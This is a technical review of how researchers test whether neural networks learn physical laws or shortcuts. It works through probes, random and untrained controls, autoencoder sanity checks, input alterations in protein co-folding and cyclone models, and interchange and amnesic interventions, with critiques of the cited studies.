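- **Prominence:** the quantity dominates the main directions that an unsupervised method finds, so a researcher can find it without labels.
- **Steerability:** moving the activations along a direction changes the quantity in the network's output without spoiling the rest.

To measure prominence, he looked for "slow" directions, along which the activations vary little during one flow but a lot between flows. A conserved quantity behaves this way.

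The first study tested a network that predicts its own internal description of a later frame, not the frame itself. Modgil compared it with an untrained network of the same design and with two trained controls. One control had the same design but was trained on non-physical motion, in which the same starting fields changed according to random linear rules. The other was trained without motion, only to give similar descriptions to shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of a single frame. The table gives the R² of linear probes, averaged over three training runs, after Modgil removed the effect of elapsed time.

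| Quantity | Untrained | Real flow | Non-physical motion | Single frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy (overall strength of local rotation) | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| Palinstrophy (how sharply rotation varies in space) | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.802 | 0.900 |
| Number of vortices | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.789 | 0.842 |
| Share of the area dominated by rotation | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.673 |
| Dissipation (rate of energy loss) | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.191 |

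The network trained on real flow failed all three of Modgil's criteria, so his confirmatory verdict was "not supported". The first criterion required a large gain over the untrained network on at least three of the five quantities, including the rotation-dominated area. Modgil required the area so that a gain in amplitude alone would not count as learned geometry. The network made large gains on enstrophy, palinstrophy and the number of vortices, but not on the area. The second criterion concerned the fluid's viscosity, which a probe predicted slightly less well from the trained network (0.457) than from the untrained one (0.481). The third concerned the prominence of enstrophy, whose correlation with the best slow direction was 0.356 in the trained network and 0.514 in the untrained one.

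Energy could not have passed a prominence test. In the untrained network, the best slow direction already had a correlation of 0.948 with energy, because energy is half the average squared velocity and the velocity field is the input. After training on real flow, the correlation fell to 0.794.

The network trained on non-physical motion is the most important control for interpreting the probe scores. It scored significantly better than the network trained on physical motion for enstrophy, palinstrophy and the number of vortices, and no worse for the other quantities. A network can therefore improve on the untrained one without learning how real fluids move, so an R² of 0.930 for enstrophy is not, on its own, good evidence that a network has learned fluid physics. Modgil adds that the comparisons are not perfectly matched, because the non-physical fields changed more slowly, which made them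 easier to predict, and only the single-frame network was trained on transformed copies.

In a network that predicted the later velocity field itself, a slow direction tracked enstrophy, an unplanned result that looked more like physics. To explore whether the direction was merely following energy, Modgil used 300 flows that all started with the same energy. The correlation with enstrophy was 0.979, against 0.177 for an untrained network, so energy could not explain it. But further exploration showed that networks that only reproduced the present frame did about as well, so predicting the future was unnecessary.

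The second study tested this explanation on new data with newly trained networks. For networks reproducing the present velocity or vorticity (the local rate of rotation), the correlations were 0.860 and 0.799, against 0.380 for the untrained control. Modgil then added a training penalty, VICReg, that keeps activations varied and uncorrelated. Prominence fell by 0.338 and 0.149, but the criterion required a fall of at least 0.20 in both cases, so the confirmatory verdict was "partially supported". The probe's R² for enstrophy rose from 0.862 to 0.933 for the velocity network and from 0.806 to 0.955 for the vorticity network, so a quantity can become easier to decode while becoming less prominent. The penalty also made the reproduced frames about 25 times less accurate, and Modgil could not separate this loss of accuracy from the penalty's effect on prominence.

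In the exploratory part of the third study, on steerability, Modgil fitted a direction to the fluid's spectral shape, which describes how the energy is divided between large and small swirls. The direction had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with spectral shape, but pushing the activations along it barely changed the output. The high correlations were also weak evidence of learning, since a direction fitted in an untrained network reached 0.96.

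He then redesigned the network so that its output depended on a small code for the flow's overall strength and received only a distorted copy of the flow's spectral shape from elsewhere. The confirmatory test used eight trained networks, five with the distorted copy and three with an undistorted one. His label-free rules found a working control for strength in all eight. They found one for shape in three of the five networks with the distorted copy, but he had required four. The other three trained networks and the untrained ones had no control for shape. The verdict was again "partially supported", and with only five networks, the true success rate for shape could be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent.

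### Concepts found without labels

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe, splits activations into many candidate concepts without labels. It approximates the activations h as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each z measures how strongly that feature is active. There are many more features than activations, but training allows only a few to be active at a time. A language model then describes each feature from texts that activate it, such as "terms related to measurements". To score the description, researchers test how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active in other text.

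Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to transformers, the networks behind most language models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Their models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and they tested both trained versions and versions with random weights. Descriptions of the random networks' features often scored about as well as descriptions of the trained networks' features, especially in the larger models. When Heap and colleagues gave a word fresh random numbers each time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance. The descriptions therefore depended on regularities in the text, which random layers can preserve or even sharpen.

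However, features of the random networks typically responded to one or a few tokens (words or pieces of words) in every layer, while those of the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average description score does not prove that autoencoders find more in a trained network than in a random one.

Other work supports this narrower reading. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared autoencoders for trained and random versions of a one-billion-parameter model. The trained model's autoencoders did better on most tests that use labelled concepts, particularly on predicting a concept from a few features and on removing misleading correlations. However, *SAEBench* warns that ordinary probes also score lower on random models, which makes the results hard to compare. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder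 Benchmarks Reliable?* also found that the test for removing misleading correlations is too unreliable to use.

Other methods show clearer differences between trained and random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features directly in a model's activations, without an autoencoder. In random versions of three models, its unsupervised search produced only one candidate in 600 attempts, and that one was incoherent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a random version of the language model GPT-2 can have high description scores but do not reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Checking whether features reappear is therefore a useful additional test.

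Simple features can matter to a trained model, too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed features tied to a single token in six language models, and the models then gave that token a lower score as the next word. A feature for the same token could be necessary with one kind of autoencoder and redundant with another, so researchers need to repeat the test when they change autoencoders.

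Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many each autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they reproduced the data fairly well (an explained variance, calculated like R², of about 0.71). The fourth recovered 43 percent.

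Researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions partly fixed at random values on real language models, whose true features are unknown. The best random version scored almost as high as the trained one on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and predicting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing facts inside the model (0.73 against 0.72).

These figures make the random versions look more capable than they are. In the most successful version, each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. That leaves room for a component of up to 0.6 in a direction the autoencoder has learned. When the random directions were fixed, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained autoencoder, and the explained variance was 0.58 against 0.85. Korznikov and colleagues present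 their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders. An autoencoder that clearly beats the random versions would provide better evidence that its features are real.

The editing result also means that interventions need random controls of their own. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a direction fitted to shuffled labels and a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activations. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses matched random edits to check whether removing features linked to personal data does more than disturb the model in general.

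### Reading one score against three controls

Suppose a network has learned to predict the motion of real pendulums, and a probe predicts from its activations whether a pendulum has enough energy to swing over the top. The probe is right 90 percent of the time, and guessing would be right half the time. For the random-label control, a researcher randomly labels each simulated run yes or no, trains the probe on some moments of the runs, and tests it on other moments of the same runs. The other controls are an untrained network and a network trained on invented motion that does not conserve energy. The table shows what the 90 percent would mean for four sets of made-up control scores.

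| Random labels | Untrained network | Trained without the law | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 90% | 90% | The probe may simply have memorised the runs. The researcher should try a simpler probe and test it on new runs. |
| 52% | 89% | 90% | The quantity is easy to read even without training, so the score is no evidence of learning. |
| 52% | 65% | 89% | Training made the quantity easier to read, but the network did not need to learn the law. |
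| 52% | 65% | 66% | Training on real motion made the quantity easier to read. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses it. |

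## Changing the input so that the law and the shortcut disagree

Researchers can test whether a network's answers follow a law by building inputs on which the law and a plausible shortcut give different answers, then checking which one the network's output matches. This test doesn't require looking at the network's activations.

Suppose a network predicts a pendulum's period from its length and the width of its swing. In the training data, all the one-metre pendulums swing 10 degrees either side of the vertical, and all the half-metre ones swing 90 degrees. The network could fit these data with the real law or with a shortcut that uses only the length. A one-metre pendulum swinging 90 degrees distinguishes the two, because the law gives a period of 2.37 seconds and the shortcut gives 2.01.

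This test would be well designed because it changes only the width of the swing, so nothing else can account for a wrong answer, and the researcher knows the correct answer. The network was also trained on this length and this width, though never together. If it had never been trained on a swing wider than 10 degrees, a wrong answer might only mean that it handles unfamiliar numbers badly.

### Drug molecules in altered binding sites

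A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by binding in a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models take a protein's sequence of residues and the chemical structure of a small molecule, the ligand, and predict the positions of all their atoms together. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3, one such model, placed about 81 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms (Å) of their measured position, compared with 38 percent for the best earlier method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.

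Forces between a ligand's atoms and the protein's atoms hold the ligand in its pocket. A model could take a shortcut by learning where proteins of a certain kind usually hold their ligands. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tests whether AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 take this shortcut.

Masters and colleagues' main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged residues hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. In one version, they replaced the 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so empties the pocket. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, to fill the pocket. In the third, they replaced each residue with one as different as possible in size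 and polarity. They also altered ligands, by giving ATP a positively charged tail and by adding methyl groups to glucose, which make it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds.

To check what physics predicts, they ran simulations that calculate the forces between atoms and estimate how often the ligand is bound.

| Input | Bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
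| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 61% | All found roughly the right position |
| Residues replaced with glycine | 42% | All kept ATP in the same position |
| Residues replaced with phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 kept ATP in the pocket; the others shifted it but still favoured the pocket |
| Residues replaced with dissimilar ones | 0% | All kept ATP in the pocket |
| ATP with a tail of charge +3 | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out; the others barely moved it |
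| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Chai-1 moved it out; the others barely moved it |
| Glucose, fully methylated | 0% | Boltz-1 kept it close to its original position; the others moved it out |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone in the emptied pocket and the simulated chance of binding fell only from 61 to 42 percent. A model that leaves ATP there may be right. The models fail much more clearly on the other two replacements, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The simulations also make one apparent success less convincing. Masters and colleagues write that Chai-1 responded as expected to the first methyl group on glucose, but in their own simulation the glucose was still bound 81 percent of the time.

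A co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere, so it cannot predict that the ligand does not bind, but it could place the ligand elsewhere or assign low confidence to its prediction. Masters and colleagues repeated the three replacements with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein-ligand complexes. Among predictions with confidence above 80 out of 100, 78 percent had the ligand in the measured position before the replacements, and 42 to 52 percent still did afterwards.

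CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the models might have memorized that complex. But the same thing happened with MEK1 and an inhibitor, a complex that was not in the training data of any of the four models. Three of them put the inhibitor in the right position and kept it there through all three replacements, while RoseTTAFold never placed it correctly. Masters and colleagues suggest a broader shortcut. Most co-folding models also receive an alignment, which is a set of related protein sequences, and the known structures of related proteins. A search for relatives of the altered protein probably returns the same ones as before, so much of the input still points to the old pocket. Running the tests without this information would show whether the models respond to the forces when the shortcut is unavailable.

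Another possible explanation is that the inputs were too strange. No natural ATP pocket consists of 11 phenylalanines, and a model that has learned something about the forces between atoms might still give a familiar answer when the input is so unusual. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 responded partially to the changed charge, which suggests that they have learned something about these forces.

Single mutations with measured effects are a fairer test, because the protein stays ordinary and the right answer comes from experiment. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared such measurements with predictions from AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. Both models predicted with limited accuracy how much a mutation deforms the protein, especially for mutations with the strongest effects. Unusual inputs are therefore unlikely to be the whole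 explanation for the models' errors, although this test covered the protein's shape, not the position of a ligand.

In a larger study, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on 200 proteins with increasing numbers of disruptive mutations. Even with 40 percent of the residues changed, its predictions for single-chain proteins kept the same overall fold on average. But the study compared each prediction with the model's own earlier one, not with a measured structure. Natural relatives can share a fold even when most of their residues differ, so the unchanged predictions may be correct. The results for 15 proteins that can switch between two folds are more informative. Feldman and colleagues mutated the regions where changes are known to trigger a switch, and the predicted structures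 still changed little.

### Predicting how strongly a drug binds

Models that predict how strongly a protein and a ligand bind can take a shortcut by recognising the ligand and ignoring the protein. Binding depends on both molecules, but some earlier models scored well on standard benchmarks even when researchers removed the protein from the input.

Boltz-2, which predicts binding strength as well as structure, may partly rely on the same shortcut. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that Boltz-2 picked out binders very well for some proteins but worse than ordinary docking software for another. It did better when the binders resembled molecules in a database that supplied much of its training data. This correlation does not prove that Boltz-2 ignores the protein, since it could also have learned more physics from familiar molecules.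 Changing the protein tests this more directly. Boltz-2's classification of compounds as active or inactive was insensitive to mutations of key residues in the binding site, and in some cases even to replacing the target protein with another.

### Did AlphaFold learn an energy function?

Proteins tend to fold into shapes with low free energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 had learned an approximate energy function and needs the alignment only to find the right region among the vast number of possible shapes. By "energy" they mean a score that is best near the protein's real structure and generally tracks how likely the protein is to adopt a given shape, rather than its literal free energy.

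To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and a candidate structure. They blanked out the candidate's own sequence and most of its side-chain atoms so that these could not be used to identify the protein it came from. They then multiplied AlphaFold's two confidence scores by the similarity between the candidate and the structure AlphaFold returned.

For 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the average rank correlation between this score and the candidates' true quality was 0.925. The correlation was 0.760 for Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand, and 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network trained to judge structures. Without an alignment or a candidate, AlphaFold predicted structures poorly, with an average TM-score of 0.408, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0.5 indicates the same fold. AlphaFold could therefore identify good structures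 that it could not find on its own. Roney and Ovchinnikov also tested the methods on a new sample of proteins from CASP14, a prediction contest, and AlphaFold again did best.

These results are good evidence that AlphaFold can judge a structure without an alignment, but it might do so by recognising how well a sequence suits a familiar kind of fold. Proteins that switch between two folds are a harder test, because both folds are real and an energy function should favour the one with lower energy. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) found that AlphaFold 2 predicted the lower-energy fold more accurately and confidently only half the time, no better than chance. In more than 280,000 predictions, versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 found both folds for 32 of 92 proteins whose structures were probably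 in the training data. In a similar number of further predictions, they found both folds for only one of seven proteins outside the training data.

Chakravarty and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold has not fully learned the energetics of folding and that some of its successes come from memorization. This is compatible with the earlier result, because two stable folds of one protein may differ much less in energy than a good candidate and a bad one. A rough energy function could therefore rank the candidates well and still fail to distinguish the two folds.

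Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined the energies implied by Boltz-2. The model starts from random noise, so repeated runs give different structures, and their frequencies define an energy-like quantity:

F = −ln p

where p is the probability of a structure or group of structures. If Boltz-2 had learned the physics, these probabilities would match those of the real protein. Hasyim developed a way to sample structures too rare to appear in ordinary runs and to correct for the extra sampling. For chignolin, a small designed protein, Boltz-2 gave a 0.0025 percent chance of leaving the folded state, while experiments put the unfolded state at about 45 percent. In units of thermal energy, the model implies a gap of 10.6 between the two states and the experiments imply 0.2.

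Boltz-2 did much better in a test with the protein p38α, which has two pockets. When the input contained only the ligand 4-FPP, Boltz-2 placed it in the first pocket in 99.97 percent of cases. When Hasyim added a second ligand, which binds in the first pocket, Boltz-2 placed 4-FPP in the other pocket in 99.99 percent of cases, as expected if the ligands compete for the first pocket. But the training data included structures with these ligand positions, so Boltz-2 could have produced the same results from memory as from physics. To determine which it used, the test would need an input for which the two give different results.

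Hasyim came closer to separating the law from the shortcut by testing Boltz-2 on complexes determined after the end of its training data. For one complex, the model found the correct ligand position 74 percent of the time, although that position was unlike those of the training ligands. For another complex, every position it predicted was 20 to 28 Å from the correct one and more similar to the training data. Boltz-2 can thus predict positions unlike its training examples, but it can also wrongly favor positions that resemble them.

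### Physics problems with irrelevant details

Language models can state many laws of physics, but their answers may also depend on details that the laws make irrelevant. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) measures this with 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in a set differ in only one detail, and a computer algebra program checks that this detail cannot affect the answer. One set asks for the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second, and mentions a laboratory floor of 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, correctly answered 36 joules each time, but the probability it gave to that answer was 2.8 times as high for the smallest floor as for the largest.

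For each set, Mishra and colleagues measured the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer y, compared with the first problem x₁:

S = max [log p(y | x₁) − log p(y | xⱼ)], for j = 2, 3, 4

A set counted as sensitive if S was at least 0.5, meaning that the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Of 140 sets, 50 percent were sensitive for Qwen and 23 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because S is the largest of three differences, random variation alone tends to make it positive, so small values are weak evidence of a shortcut. S also measures a loss of confidence, which does not always lead to a wrong answer.

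The largest effects are harder to dismiss. In a problem whose answer was 6.928 newton-metres, adding an irrelevant torque of 6.9 newton-metres cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 23,000. The likely shortcut is to copy a number that looks like a plausible answer. But 6.9 is also the correct answer rounded to two figures, so part of the drop may come from the model rounding its answer. Across 100 sets with a distracting quantity in the right units, how close the distractor was to the correct answer had almost no linear correlation with S (0.074), so copying near matches cannot explain most of the sensitivity.

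Mishra and colleagues then tested whether Qwen's activations showed which sets were sensitive before it answered. A linear probe ranked a sensitive set above an insensitive one 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that used only the uncertainty of the model's output did so 73 percent of the time, and there were too few data to establish a difference between the probe and the classifier.

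Two interventions tested whether this internal signal caused the sensitivity. First, Mishra and colleagues switched off four attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in a text. In 20 strongly affected sets, this turned the fall in probability into a rise nearly as large, on average, while random edits of the same size had almost no effect. The heads influence how the distractor affects the answer, but switching them off did not simply make Qwen ignore it.

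The second intervention pushed the activations of insensitive sets along the probe's own direction. This increased their sensitivity, but even a push of twice the usual size made only 37 percent of them sensitive. The signal that predicted the loss of confidence was therefore at most part of the cause. Switching off heads in the same way had no reliable effect in Llama or in a larger model trained to reason.

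### Storms that look alike

Researchers can sometimes find existing inputs on which a shortcut fails, rather than building them. In tropical cyclones, lower central pressure generally means stronger winds. In moderate storms, changes in pressure come with visible changes in the clouds. But once a storm is intense and has a clear eye, satellite images at 905 and 915 hectopascals can look almost identical. A model that relies on general appearance should therefore do worse on intense storms.

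Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, tested this with TC-Bench, a collection of satellite images and measurements from cyclones around the world. They trained linear probes to read pressure and wind speed from the activations of general-purpose vision models, without changing the models themselves. The probes' errors rose sharply for storms with pressures below 980 hectopascals.

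They also tested a relation between pressure and wind. For air circling a storm at speed v and distance r from its centre, the forces approximately satisfy

v²/r + fv = (1/ρ) dp/dr

where ρ is the density of the air, dp/dr is the rate at which pressure rises away from the centre, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Since f is smaller near the equator, a storm there needs a higher v to balance the same pressure gradient. Among storms of similar central pressure, those at low latitudes should therefore have stronger winds. The difference in wind speed recovered by the probes was off by about 20 percent for moderate storms and 55 percent for intense ones.

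This is weaker evidence of a broken physical law than it may seem. Estimates from imprecise probes tend towards the average, which shrinks the difference between two groups of storms even if the activations contain some information about the relation. But limits in the images don't explain all of the errors. A network that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch to predict pressure made smaller errors on the same intense storms, so the images contained information that the probes had not recovered from the vision models.

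A more common test of generalisation had not revealed the problem. Yao and colleagues trained probes on data from all but one weather agency, and the probes did well when tested on data from the agency left out. Most of the storms in that data were still moderate, and appearance is a reliable guide to pressure in moderate storms.

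## Overwriting a quantity inside the network

Researchers can find out whether a network's answers follow a law by altering its inputs, but to find out which internal quantities produce those answers, they have to intervene on the activations.

### The interchange test

Liao and Cao used an interchange, which replaces the value of a quantity in one run with its value from another. The procedure has five steps:

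1. Fit a linear probe for the quantity φ (here, energy) to the activations h of one layer. Divide the probe's weights w by their length to get a direction û of length 1.
2. Run the network on a target state s and a donor state s′, and record the activations from both runs.
3. Replace the target's reading along û with the donor's: h_new = h(s) + û [û · h(s′) − û · h(s)].
4. Complete the target's run from h_new, and record the change Δg in some number g taken from the output.
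5. Repeat this for many pairs of states, and calculate the transfer correlation τ = corr(Δg, Δφ), where Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s).

If the output follows the donor's energy, τ is close to 1. If the output ignores it, τ is close to 0.

Suppose a layer has two activations and û = (0.6, 0.8). The target's activations are (1, 2), which gives a reading of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The donor's are (3, 4), which gives a reading of 5.0. The edit adds the difference, 2.8, along û, giving (2.68, 4.24), which has the donor's reading. If the rest of the network computes 4h₁ − 3h₂, the output is −2 both before and after the edit, so the quantity is readable but has no effect. If the rest of the network computes h₁ + h₂, the output rises from 3 to 6.92. Donors with readings of 1.2 and 3.2 would change this second output by −1.4 and +1.4. Each change is 1.4 times the change in the reading, so τ is exactly 1.

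Liao and Cao added two controls. In one they fitted the probe to shuffled energy values, and in the other they used a random direction. Both should give a τ near zero. If they don't, the output responds to almost any edit, and a high τ for the real direction means little. Since a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes, they also compared the slope for the real direction with the slope for a random one.

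The table gives their main results. Poseidon-B is a publicly available 158-million-parameter network that other researchers trained to predict how fluids and similar systems behave.

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, network's own prediction | τ, added output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Body pulled to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
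| Planetary orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Poseidon-B, simulated flows | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

For the last column, Liao and Cao froze the network and trained a small added part, called a head, to compute the quantity from the network's activations. For the pendulum, the head computed the turning point of the swing, which depends only on the energy. They then repeated the interchange and measured the head's output. They conclude that the same direction goes from unused to used as soon as training rewards the quantity.

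### What the two columns measure

The head's result says very little about the original network. Suppose that the head is linear and has the same weights as the probe. After the edit, its output is

w · h_new + b = w · h(s′) + b

which is the probe's own estimate for the donor. A good probe would then guarantee a τ close to 1, whatever the original network did with the energy. A more complicated head can also draw on other directions, so its τ can be lower, but it is still a second readout that the researchers attached themselves. Its result is useful mainly as a check that the edit changes the energy information at all. Even this check is less secure than the table suggests, because a more conservative analysis of the pendulum gave a τ of +0.17 instead of +0.97.

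A fairer comparison would be to train a second network from the start on a task that requires energy, then measure that network's own output. Liao and Cao did train some networks this way, but at least one of their comparisons mixes results from the two kinds of network. They list energy in a wave system as decodable at 0.99 and unused. According to their text, however, energy was decodable at only 0.13 in the network that predicted the wave's next state. The 0.99 matches a different network, which was trained on the energy itself.

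The near-zero values for the network's own prediction have another weakness. Liao and Cao took g from a single coordinate of the predicted state, which for a pendulum would be the angle or the angular velocity. If a network did use energy, a donor with more energy would make it predict a faster swing, which means a higher velocity for a pendulum moving right and a more negative velocity for one moving left. Over many pairs these changes would cancel out, and τ would be near zero although the network used the energy every time. Calculating the energy of the predicted state and comparing it with the donor's energy would avoid the problem. Until someone does this, the best reason to believe that the network ignores energy is that, in the equations of motion, angle and velocity alone determine the next state.

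Quantities that are linear functions of the output cause the opposite error. For two bodies joined by a spring, total momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities, which are part of the network's output. A direction that carries the velocities towards the output therefore also carries information about momentum. Overwriting it changes the prediction even if the network never computes the momentum or uses the fact that it is conserved. Liao and Cao recognise this and report such quantities separately. In Poseidon-B, for example, the total of one velocity component had a τ of +0.06 in the middle of the network but +0.36 close to the output.

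Liao and Cao report a τ of −1.02 for the spring's momentum, but a correlation cannot be lower than −1. The number is probably a slope, which would mean that the output changed by about as much as the momentum but in the opposite direction. Their appendix also gives −0.69 for the same case. The minus sign is puzzling too. The arbitrary choice between û and −û cannot explain it, because û appears twice in the formula for the edit and reversing it changes nothing. They describe their cleanest control as a comparison between this −1.02 and the +0.60 they got from a head trained to output a nonlinear function of the momentum, but that comparison depends on the faulty number and, once again, on an added head.

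### Twelve models with the same probe score

Liao and Cao also claim that measuring use can predict failures that a probe misses. They tested twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, but six of the models had an out-of-distribution accuracy of only 0.14, while the other six scored 1.00. The "deployment gap", which is τ for the added head minus τ for the network's own output, was about −0.13 for the models that failed and +0.66 for those that succeeded. Its correlation with accuracy across the twelve models was 0.97.

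The models fall into two tight clusters, so this correlation rests on closer to two data points than twelve. Any measurement that differed between the clusters would correlate with accuracy about as well, even if it had nothing to do with whether the models use the quantity. Adding models with intermediate accuracies would make this a real test.

The meaning of the gap is also unclear. A network that uses a quantity for its own output should have a high τ for that quantity, and so a small gap. Liao and Cao therefore advise other researchers to treat a large gap as a sign that the quantity is unused, but they treat a large gap in the twelve models as a sign of use. The two interpretations cannot both be right under their definition. The experiment illustrates that models with identical probe scores can behave in opposite ways on unfamiliar data, but it is weak evidence that the interchange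 test can predict that behaviour.

### Copies that hide use

Liao and Cao's results show how a second copy of information can make a network seem not to use it. They trained heads to output a pendulum's energy from layers of different widths. τ was 0.70 with 16 units but only 0.19 with 64, although the probe's R² was 0.98 in both cases and the heads were trained only to output the energy. A low τ for one direction in a wide layer is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the quantity. Liao and Cao partly addressed this by replacing up to 16 directions at once in the pendulum network, which still had no effect on the next-state prediction.

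The Poseidon-B result is more open to this objection. Liao and Cao edited the narrowest part of the network, but Poseidon-B is a U-Net, a design in which extra connections carry information from early layers straight to late ones. Information about kinetic energy could have reached the output without passing through the edited layer.

One way to deal with copies is to remove all of them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the directions it used from the activations. They repeated this with new probes until none could beat always guessing the most common answer, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's original task of filling in hidden words, on which the unedited model was right about 57 percent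 of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 84.4% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 78.3% | 13.2% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 90.7% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
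| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Part of speech matters to BERT's predictions. The beginnings and ends of phrases are about as easy to decode as part of speech, but removing information about them hardly changed the predictions. When the words were visible and BERT only had to reproduce them, removing this information even raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0 percent to 94.2 for one kind of boundary and 94.3 for the other. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT has finished using this information in earlier layers.

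The random control is essential for interpreting the results on grammatical relations, which Elazar and colleagues list among the properties that are important for word prediction. Removing the relations cut accuracy from 57 to 4.7 percent, and random removal cut it by exactly as much. The procedure called for deleting 820 directions, but BERT has only 768 activations per word, so almost nothing can have been left. With visible words, accuracy was 7.1 percent after removing the relations and 12.3 percent after random removal, which is only slightly better evidence that the relations are important.

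The deleted directions may also have carried other properties that correlate with the one under study. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on hidden words rose from 33.3 to 66.5 percent, which is higher than the unedited model's accuracy. But the labels also gave the model information about the hidden word that it had never had, so the recovery doesn't prove that the deletion removed only part of speech.

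When the words were visible, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation across the six properties between a probe's accuracy on a property and the damage from removing that property. Six properties are too few to rule out a relation.

### Edits that create a new route

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three internal units. For an input x, the units are h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first unit also contains x but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always zero.

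With an input of 1 and a donor input of 5, an interchange along an equal mixture of the first two units, û = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output. The interchange looks like a complete success, even though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. The edit took the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which has no influence on the output, and used it to switch on the second, which is normally inactive.

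Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then name one of them again as the giver of something. The correct completion is the other person's name, as the receiver. Earlier work had found that the model passes along information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carries this information, using distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method uses gradient descent to find the direction whose interchange best produces the intended change in the output, rather than fitting a probe.

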